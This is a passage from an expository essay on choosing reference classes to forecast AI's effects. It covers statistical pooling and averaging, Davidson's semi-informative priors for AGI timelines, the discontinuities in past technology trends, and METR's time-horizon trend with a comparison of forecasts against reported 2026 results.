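|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 30 of 100 | 1 | −61.1 | 124.2 |
| By owner's experience | 8 of 50 experienced, 22 of 50 new | 2 | −56.3 | **116.6** |
| By experience and by whether the name begins with A–M or N–Z | 5 of 25 and 3 of 25 experienced, 10 of 25 and 12 of 25 new | 4 | −55.8 | 119.6 |

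We would therefore forecast a 16% chance of closure for a new restaurant with an experienced owner, rather than 30%. Splitting by name as well fits the past slightly better, as any further split will, but not by enough to justify estimating two more rates.

Cheng notes that the criterion only ranks the classes somebody has proposed and can't find the best possible one. That is enough for a trial, where the court only needs to decide which side's class is better. Franklin considers the approach workable but prefers methods that first find the traits correlated with the outcome. For Franklin, the ideal class is then the cases that share all the relevant traits with the one at hand, if there are enough of them.

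AIC is an unreliable way to choose a reference class when there are only a dozen technologies. Imagine twelve past technologies, six of which kept improving after their release, as AI tools have. Four of those six transformed their industry, but only one of the other six did. Splitting the technologies by whether they kept improving gives an AIC of 17.0, which is better than the 18.3 for a single class. Now suppose a historian persuades us that one more of the technologies that stopped improving was transformative. The split then has an AIC of 19.3 and the single class 18.6, so we would choose the single class. One debatable judgment would therefore change both the choice of class and the forecast for AI.

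Searching for traits makes this worse. If five of twelve technologies succeeded, an irrelevant trait that divides the twelve in half has a 1.5% chance of putting all five successes on the same side. Someone who considers a hundred such traits should expect to find one or two that do this, and adding any one of them to the model would improve its AIC by a wide margin. AIC can also only compare models of the same data, so if the skeptic brings a list of programming tools and the opponent a list of general-purpose technologies, they have to merge the lists and agree on one outcome before using it.

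Large amounts of data make these difficulties much smaller. Buchholz argues that some deep neural networks can use many traits without overfitting, so with enough observations they work like a class that is both narrow and reliable. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), Roth and Tolbert show how to settle disagreements between two models that make many predictions. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to the hospital, and we collect the patients for whom one model's figure is much higher than the other's. If that model averages 30% for these patients and the other averages 20%, but 21% actually return, we lower the first model's figures for them. Each correction reduces the corrected model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end with two models that rarely disagree.

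Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 cases would be enough for two fairly accurate models to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of cases. The method needs many cases on which the models disagree and whose outcomes we can observe, so it can't settle a dispute about AI's eventual effect on employment. It could help with narrower questions that have many cases, such as which firms will adopt a coding tool next year.

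### Pooling a narrow class with a broad one

We don't have to choose between a narrow class and a broad one. Statisticians often use partial pooling, which takes a weighted average of the two rates and gives the narrow class more weight as it gains cases:

estimate = *w* × (narrow rate) + (1 − *w*) × (broad rate), where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of cases in the narrow class, and *m* depends on how much narrow classes differ from one another. If their true rates are spread around the broad rate *p* with a standard deviation of *s*, then

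*m* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*² − 1

Suppose 30% of a town's restaurants close within a year, but on one street three of five did, or 60%. If true rates typically differ between streets by about 10 percentage points, *m* is 20 and *w* is 5/25, or 0.2. The forecast for a new restaurant on that street is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. If the street had 80 restaurants and the same 60% rate, *w* would be 0.8 and the forecast 54%. This adjustment is usually called shrinkage because it pulls the narrow rate toward the broad one.

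The method handles small classes better than Reichenbach's rule, which has to treat five cases as either enough or not enough. But we need to know *s*. The town's records show how much streets differ, but nobody has comparable records for technologies, so there we have to guess.

The programming tools show how much the pooled estimate depends on the guess for *s*. Of the six tools counted earlier, only the compiled languages FORTRAN and COBOL came to produce most professional code, so someone who classes AI with compilers has a narrow rate of 100% from two cases and a broad rate of 33%. The pooled estimate is 39% if *s* is 10 percentage points and 72% if it is 30. Both guesses are defensible, so a forecaster should report both results rather than hide the assumption behind a single figure.

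### Averaging classes that don't contain each other

When classes merely overlap, a forecaster can average their rates in two common ways. One is the arithmetic mean, which for rates of 1% and 50% is 25.5%. The other converts each probability to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averages those, and converts the result back to a probability. This gives 9.1% and is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1.

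The arithmetic mean is right if we believe that exactly one of the classes applies and each weight is our probability that it is that one. With a 50% chance that the true rate is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 50%, the overall probability is 25.5%. Averaging log odds makes more sense if we think each class gives an imperfect estimate of the same quantity. A very low rate pulls this average down much more than it does an arithmetic mean, which the highest rates dominate. A rate of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity, which makes the combined probability zero even if the other rates are high, so people usually replace zeros with a small number.

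Either kind of average can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a skeptic proposes four classes: page builders, no-code platforms, fourth-generation languages and CASE tools. In each, the rate of some large effect on programmers is 5%. The opponent proposes one class, general-purpose technologies, with a rate of 60%. Weighting the five classes equally gives an average of 16%. But the skeptic's four classes are closely related and their outcomes may share a cause, so we might reasonably treat them as one class. The average then rises to 32.5%, only because we divided the same evidence into fewer classes.

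If *j* estimates all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they contain about as much information as *j* / (1 + (*j* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For four classes with a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. Loui's formula for combining classes is even more sensitive to correlation. It combines two independent classes with rates of 80% into an estimate of 94%, but if the two classes contain mostly the same cases, the right answer is still about 80%.

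### Who chooses the weights

In a 2020 post, *Multitudinous outside views*, the superforecaster David Manheim argued for using several reference classes. His example was predicting how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un would live. Male life expectancy there was 68, while Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A better class might be dictators, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear program, though that last class contains only Kim. Manheim concluded that every reference class depends on a model of what matters. For AI's effects, he guessed that the economist Robin Hanson would choose past technologies that people had expected to change everything, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky might choose the evolution of intelligence.

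Manheim recommends consulting several reference classes and the models behind them. He said in the comments that an earlier post by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, "Model Combination and Adjustment", already covered nearly everything he had been trying to say. He agreed with Muehlhauser that averaging several models is better than using a single model, but worse than working out what can be learned from each one. He gives the example of a forecasting tournament in which some other superforecasters built models of asset prices from historical data. Manheim instead based his forecasts on option prices, which already reflect what traders expect, and scored much better.

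One objection is that choosing the weights brings the inside view back. Manheim had made a similar point, writing that if the choice of outside view is subjective, it seems to be "inside-views all the way down". One commenter wanted to weight classes by relevance, but noticed that nobody can list all the possible classes, and that the ones that come to mind reflect the forecaster's past experience. The commenter advised widening the range of uncertainty. Manheim doubted that weights were the answer, and expected that understanding causes and then applying reference classes would work better.

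The objection is correct, but the exercise is still useful. Weights can only move an average between the lowest and highest rates in the set, and anyone can change the written weights and see what happens. More elaborate models can be worse in this respect. Manheim describes people forecasting deaths from COVID-19 who began with a simple trend and wide uncertainty, then moved to an epidemic model and ran it 100 times with different assumptions about how fast the virus spread. They trusted the model's narrow range too much, and the model failed when schools reopened or treatments improved.

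### Dozens of classes for superhuman AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries this kind of averaging on a large scale. It collects dozens of reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that exceeds human abilities, to estimate how likely such a system is to cause human extinction and what share of the resources now available to people it would control. The paper won a prize in Open Philanthropy's contest for essays on AI.

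Freitas-Groff sorts the classes into groups and averages the estimates in each, reducing the weight of classes that are largely redundant and of those that seem less relevant. These are the arithmetic means for extinction over fifty years:

| Group of classes | Rate |
|---|---|
| Species that died out when a more intelligent or newly capable species appeared | 6.69% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% |
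| Products with a serious defect | 2.29% |
| Damage from AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

Across the groups, the weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75%, and the geometric mean, calculated from odds, is 0.032%, more than a hundred times lower. The document's range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Its range for the share of resources that AI would control is 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%. Some of the classes measure only a rough substitute for the outcome. For example, the figure for products includes recalled cars and meat. The figure for past inventions depends on an assumption about how to treat an outcome that has never happened.

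Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, accepts that it requires judgment, and offers the figures as a starting point. The work helps readers see which classes they would have to rely on to reach a high or low number. Most of the weight goes to the species group, so anyone who finds that comparison unconvincing should expect a much lower figure.

The estimates in the species group also depend heavily on how wide the class is. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, so a class containing only humans gives a rate of 50%. Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has wiped out species in this way, so averaging over all eight great ape species gives 6.25%. Averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. The group includes all three figures, but they all come from a single event, the spread of humans.

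## Turning a list of past cases into a probability

None of the six programming tools counted earlier led to a sustained fall in the number of programmers, but that doesn't guarantee that a seventh won't. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate a probability from such a record.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that a sunrise has the same unknown chance *p* each day, and that before we see any sunrises, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success at the next trial is then

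(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession is the ordinary success rate with two imaginary trials added, one success and one failure. Three sunrises in three days give a probability of 4/5 that the sun will rise the next day, rather than certainty. After *n* trials with no successes, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2).

For a seventh programming tool, the rule gives 1/8, or 12.5%. But growing demand for software may explain all six results. If we count them as a single failure, the rule gives 1/3. We have to decide how many independent trials we have seen before we can apply the rule.

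### Why the rule misleads for AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried using the rule to estimate how likely AGI was to arrive by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

AI researchers usually date their field from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then is a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 was

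1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 65/81 ≈ 20%

Davidson thought this was too high. Applied in 1956, with no earlier trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. Later estimates are still too optimistic because the run of failures is the only thing that lowers them. By the same reasoning, we would expect a building that has stood for a month to stand for about one more, though we know that most buildings last far longer.

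The early estimates also depend on trial length. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. By 2020 trial length hardly matters, as monthly trials also give about 20% for AGI by 2036. The starting value of 50% is therefore the main problem.

### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept Laplace's assumption of a constant but unknown chance, and let the forecaster choose four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves unstated:

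- The **first-trial probability**, 1/*N*, is the chance of success at the first trial, before any failures.
- The number of **virtual successes**, *v*, sets how firmly we hold that first estimate. A larger number means that failures change it less.
- The **start date** is when we begin to count failures.
- The **trial definition** is what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.

After *n* failures, the chance of success at the next trial is

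1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability we hold before considering some body of evidence, and this one is semi-informative because it uses a little outside knowledge about how hard such projects are.

Suppose we arrive in an unfamiliar country and see no rain for ten days. If we began by giving rain a 1/2 chance each day, we now give it 1/12. If we began at 1/50, we now give it 1/60, because we already expected ten dry days. The number of virtual successes, *v*, also matters. Starting from 1/100, 50 failures lower the estimate to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1, to 1/150 if *v* is 1, and only to 1/105 if *v* is 10. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 much too large and the drop to 1/105 much too small, and preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

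His main choice for yearly trials was a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* means even odds of success within *N* − 1 trials, so someone who held this view in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2255. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance by the end of 2036 is

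1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2%

On the same record, Laplace's rule gave nearly five times as much. The failures have surprisingly little effect on the lower forecast. Had research begun only in 2021, the same inputs would give 5.1% for the first 16 years, so 64 years without AGI reduce the forecast by less than a percentage point. A skeptic who gives a figure well below 4% must have thought from the start that AGI was extremely hard, and can't base that figure on the failures since 1956.

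The 1/300 and the 4% are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful visual guide to the method, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4% instead of 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would produce a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

### The classes behind the 1/300

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability.

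| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly |
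| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successes from fields such as physics, medicine and transportation. These took a median of 75 years. His supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades, and AGI met both conditions.

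A list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, as Davidson recognized. Taking the 75 years at face value gives a first-trial probability of 1/76 and about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's cautious reading is a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. This correction for unlisted failures cuts the estimate by more than half, but nobody has counted those failures.

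The second and third classes set upper limits. The probability that AGI arrives in a given year can't exceed the probability that some transformative technology does, and Davidson assumed that history contains only two developments on that scale. The third class is a check on the method. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and the method implies that several will arrive within a decade, the first-trial probability is too high.

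The fourth class, mathematical conjectures, has the best data. In 2014, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia for *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, and it updated their status in 2020. About half were resolved within 100 years. Davidson trusted this class least because he doubted that settling a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

In a shorter account, Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson says he deliberately included some classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. This guards against a one-sided selection, but it also makes a middling answer partly a result of which classes he chose. He settled on 1/300 by judgment, without a formula for combining the classes, and thought others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

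### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at Davidson's main choices. The lowest and highest values are at or beyond the edge of what he thought defensible, except for the 2000 start date, which he took seriously because computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around then.

| Input | Values | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
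| First-trial probability | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Virtual successes | 0.1 to 10 | 1.6% to 5.1% |
| Start date | 1650 to 2000 | 2.3% to 4.8% |
| Trial definition | Years, researchers or computation | 4%, 8% or 15% |

The first-trial probability matters most. The start date would matter more if we moved it back to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. The estimate would then fall to 0.2%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counted as much as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate returned to about 3%.

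### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers had spent on AI. He used a percentage because of a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology *A* grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*

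Here *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* describes whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. If *φ* is below 1, as data on twentieth-century research suggest, *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1−*φ*)), where *R* is total researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in *R* then raises *A* by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% when *φ* is 0.5. Davidson also assumes that every 1% rise in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

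The number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year on average between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson took that as the normal rate behind the 1/300. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades. At that speed, one calendar year contains as many 1% increases as about 2.5 normal years, so the record to 2020 amounts to 159 normal years of failure, and the period to 2036 adds about 40 more. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

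40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

Faster growth means more past failures as well as more future attempts, but with a first-trial probability this low, the extra future attempts have the larger effect.

For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop any AI system. To convert between research and computation, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that time, and 44 is about five and a half doublings, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run cost $100 million by that year, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

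Davidson's central figure for computation, 15%, also draws on comparisons with biology. One version assumes even odds of AGI by the time developers use as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations. Another uses the computation performed by all nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. He conceded that these comparisons depart from the spirit of an outside view.

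To reach his overall estimate of 8%, he starts with weights of 30% each on years, researchers and computation, and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights to account for the failure to build AGI before 2020. The adjustment works as it would for a button that a coin toss has set to have either an 80% or a 1% chance of making a sound. If we press it and hear nothing, the 1% setting becomes more likely, and our estimate for the next press falls from about 40% to 14%. In the same way, versions that gave AGI a high chance of arriving before 2020 lose weight. Choices less favorable to AGI bring the overall estimate down to 1%, and more favorable ones raise it to 18%.

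### Objections and replies

Critics object that AI research had no clear first trial, and that its chance of success in 1957 is a poor guide to later years. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because later researchers needed the work of earlier ones. Davidson agrees that treating research as a series of identical trials is unrealistic. His simplest reply is that a forecaster who thinks success was impossible in the first decade can start counting in 1966.

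He also built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes success very unlikely at first and more likely later. When he held the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed, the 4.2% estimate for 2036 rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with 100. The estimates stay close because the model leaves open how many achievements remain, so only one might be left. If we knew that three unrelated achievements remained, Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance by 2036, and the chance of all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The reply therefore works only for someone who has no idea how many achievements remain.

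Robin Hanson, in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), worried that the framework omits too many important details. Its probabilities are highest at the start date and decline from there. If the true probabilities rise to a peak much later, the model will be most wrong about the chance of an early arrival, which is what Davidson was estimating. Hanson would have trusted it more for the median date. Davidson argues that other reasonable curves that assume the same difficulty for AGI would change the answer by less than a factor of two. Even if that is right, the estimate still depends on the 1/300.

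Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed Davidson's report, thought that a figure such as 7.3% was too precise for inputs this vague and subjective, and suggested a wider range or no single number. Davidson rounded the final figure to 8% and says that precision beyond one significant figure isn't meaningful. He also accepts that he might choose the same inputs under a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI, even though the answer ought to change.

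### Using the prior after 2021

Some inputs have grown faster than Davidson's cautious assumptions. In his 2021 report, the largest training run to date was OpenAI's GPT-3, at about $4.6 million, and in his cautious version the cost reached $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The number of researchers has also become harder to interpret now that AI systems write much of the leading companies' code.

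The model treats every year without AGI as one more failure, whatever happened in it. With yearly trials, counting 2026 as the seventieth failure lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. Davidson calculated that his overall estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. But AI progressed rapidly in those years. In 2021 he listed scientific research among the tasks on which AI was not close to matching people. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge used an AI model to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced on August 1 that an unreleased model had made ten more mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős.

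These results also undermine one of the four classes. The rate of 1/170 a year comes from conjectures that only people were working on, so it is no longer a good guide to how long a conjecture will stay open. This has little effect on the prior, because Davidson gave the class little weight. The results matter much more as direct evidence of what AI can do, which he deliberately excluded.

Davidson intended the prior as a starting point to be updated with such evidence. To do this, we convert the prior to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't. A prior of 4.6% gives odds of 4.6 to 95.4. If recent progress is ten times as probable if AGI will arrive by then, the odds become 46 to 95.4, which is a probability of about 33%. The ratios in this table are only illustrations.

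| Prior chance of AGI by 2036 | After evidence with a ratio of 10 | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2.6% | 21% | 73% |
| 4.6% | 33% | 83% |

With a likelihood ratio of 100, even someone who began at 1% should now give AGI even odds. The argument then depends much more on the size of the ratio than on 1956 and the 1/300. A skeptic can argue that the ratio is small because expert systems also made impressive progress before they stalled, so progress is fairly common even when the goal is far away. An opponent can answer that the ratio is large because no earlier AI method settled famous open problems. To check either claim, we would need to know how often past fields made comparable progress and then failed to reach their goal, which again means choosing a reference class.

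## Using past trends and past jumps

Davidson's prior counts the years in which nobody built AGI but leaves out how much AI improved during them, while trend extrapolation uses only the improvement. Extrapolation is usually a better guide than a list of past technologies when the series measures the thing we want to forecast, has a good number of data points, and reaches back further than we want to look ahead. For example, a restaurant's own books are more useful than other restaurants' books for predicting its takings next month, but the fate of other restaurants is more useful for predicting whether it will still be open in ten years.

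Extrapolating a trend still requires a reference class. Someone who expects a trend to continue is assuming that similar trends usually do, and we can check this by finding out how often they continued, changed slope or jumped.

### Cost curves and held-out years

The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. The best-known case is computer chips, which became cheaper and faster as the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law). Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how reliably such trends continue. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly been falling. For every possible past year, they forecast later costs by assuming that the average rate over the latest six years of data up to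 then would continue, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

Their model assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and that later years don't undo the shocks. The average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, made from *m* yearly changes, should then grow in proportion to

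τ + τ²/*m*

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in estimating the steady rate. With five yearly changes, the expression is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 100 for a 20-year forecast, so the typical error (its square root) is about nine times as large. With 16 changes, the 20-year value falls to 45.

Actual errors grew with time in this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because good years tended to follow good years. More than about 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the method stop working. Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar panel prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be higher than the 2013 price.

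A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasting costs from the total amount produced so far was only slightly more accurate than forecasting them from the date alone.

These results support trend extrapolation, with two reservations that matter for AI. First, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, so their conclusions cover only technologies that improved over the whole record. A forecaster in the middle of a trend can't know whether a technology will be one of those. Second, technologies that improved faster were harder to predict. The typical yearly shock, in logarithms, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Milk got cheaper by about 2% a year, with shocks of about 2%, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, and a typical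 shock could double or halve it.

### How often trends jump

Researchers at AI Impacts, who also compiled the list of conjectures that Davidson used, looked for trends that had suddenly broken upward. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a series had been rising by 2 units a year and an invention takes it from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly didn't belong to it.

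| Type of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 | 53% |
| 100 years or more | 15 | 39% |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 12 | 32% |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes all the large, robust jumps to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles, and a ceramic that carries electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

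Some of these jumps came from steady progress that the measured trend did not capture. Airplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but they had no effect on the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly the whole way. The record then rose to about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A forecaster who had followed the speed and range of airplanes could have seen the jump coming. AI capability could likewise improve smoothly while its usefulness for a particular job rises suddenly, once models become reliable enough to do the job unsupervised.

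The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It counts 12 of them (24%) as having made a big jump, and guesses that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These judgments are based mostly on encyclopedia articles. A commenter from AI Impacts replied that the group had studied eight of the 50, nearly all of which the paper had marked as likely jumps, and had confirmed three. For a randomly chosen technology, something like 10% over its whole history seems a reasonable base rate for a large, robust jump, and the rate for any particular decade is much lower.

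The choice of measure also affects the count. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in the 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as ship size, and 0.7 in the other 22. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but it isn't clear that they were any cheaper for the same destruction. A jump on one AI test is therefore weaker evidence than a jump in what the same money buys. The two AI trends in the collection were smooth. Chess programs' ratings never jumped ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that revived interest in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of its short trend.

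Changes in the rate of growth were also common. Grace counted sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterward than before.

### The time horizon

People who argue about the pace of AI often cite a trend published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It tracks the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. The researchers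 paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks, timed the successful attempts, and had each model try every task about eight times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. Models' horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore succeed on about 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, about 20% of five-hour tasks.

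OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while the best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. On average, the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long a model works on it, since models usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR timed started each task with no background on it. When METR tried the method on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it, so a task that takes a newcomer an hour might take an insider 3 to 12 minutes.

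### A forecast for November 2026

Suppose someone in March 2025 had wanted to forecast the longest time horizon in November 2026, 20 months later. Starting from one hour, a doubling every seven months gives

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

The forecaster could also have assumed no change, or used only the models released in 2024, whose horizons doubled every 143 days.

| Method | Forecast for November 2026 |
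|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour |
| 2019–2025 trend | 7 hours |
| The same trend, with its confidence interval | 6 to 13 hours |
| Rate among 2024 models only | 19 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's results for that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The forecast from the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of nearly four, and the forecast of no change was too low by a factor of 27. The result also fell outside the confidence interval, because the interval reflects how precisely METR had measured the past rate and doesn't allow for the chance that the rate will change.

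Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that we should have expected a miss of about this size. A doubling every seven months is an increase of about 1.2 a year in natural logarithms, faster than anything in their collection. If the relation they found between speed and unpredictability held at that speed, a 20-month forecast from six years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of four or five. The comparison is rough because their data are costs, not test results, but it would have justified a much wider range than 6 to 13 hours.

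The acceleration doesn't count as a jump under AI Impacts' definition, which requires a lead of at least ten years over the old trend. That trend would have reached 27 hours after 33 months, so the models were about 13 months early. To be ten years ahead of a trend this fast, a model would need a horizon more than 100,000 times as long as expected, so measuring jumps in years makes them look rare in fast-moving fields. The change is better described as a new rate of growth.

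The comparison also mixes two sets of tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set, which contained few tasks that long, and the 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set. That figure understates the progress since March 2025 if the new tasks are harder for a model than old tasks that take people equally long, and overstates it if METR overestimated how long the new tasks would take people.

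The best check is to run the same models on both sets. METR (2026) did this for many models when it enlarged the old set that January, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the error in human times. It finds that a consistent bias as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 gives about 12 hours, still well above 7 hours. We can therefore be fairly confident that progress beat the 2025 trend, but not that it beat it by a factor of four.

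The same increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the older part of the trend than on the rise from one hour to 27 hours, which is outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

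The forecast also covers only tasks whose answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why a bend is hard to date

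No exponential trend can continue forever. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off near a limit. Growth in time horizons could level off too, because it depends on spending, computing power and researchers' effort, none of which can multiply indefinitely. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the slowdown would come.

The early part of an S-curve is nearly identical to an exponential. The table shows three series that all start at one hour and initially double every seven months. One has no limit, and the others level off at 10,000 hours and 100 hours.

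| Months from start | No limit | Limit of 10,000 hours | Limit of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
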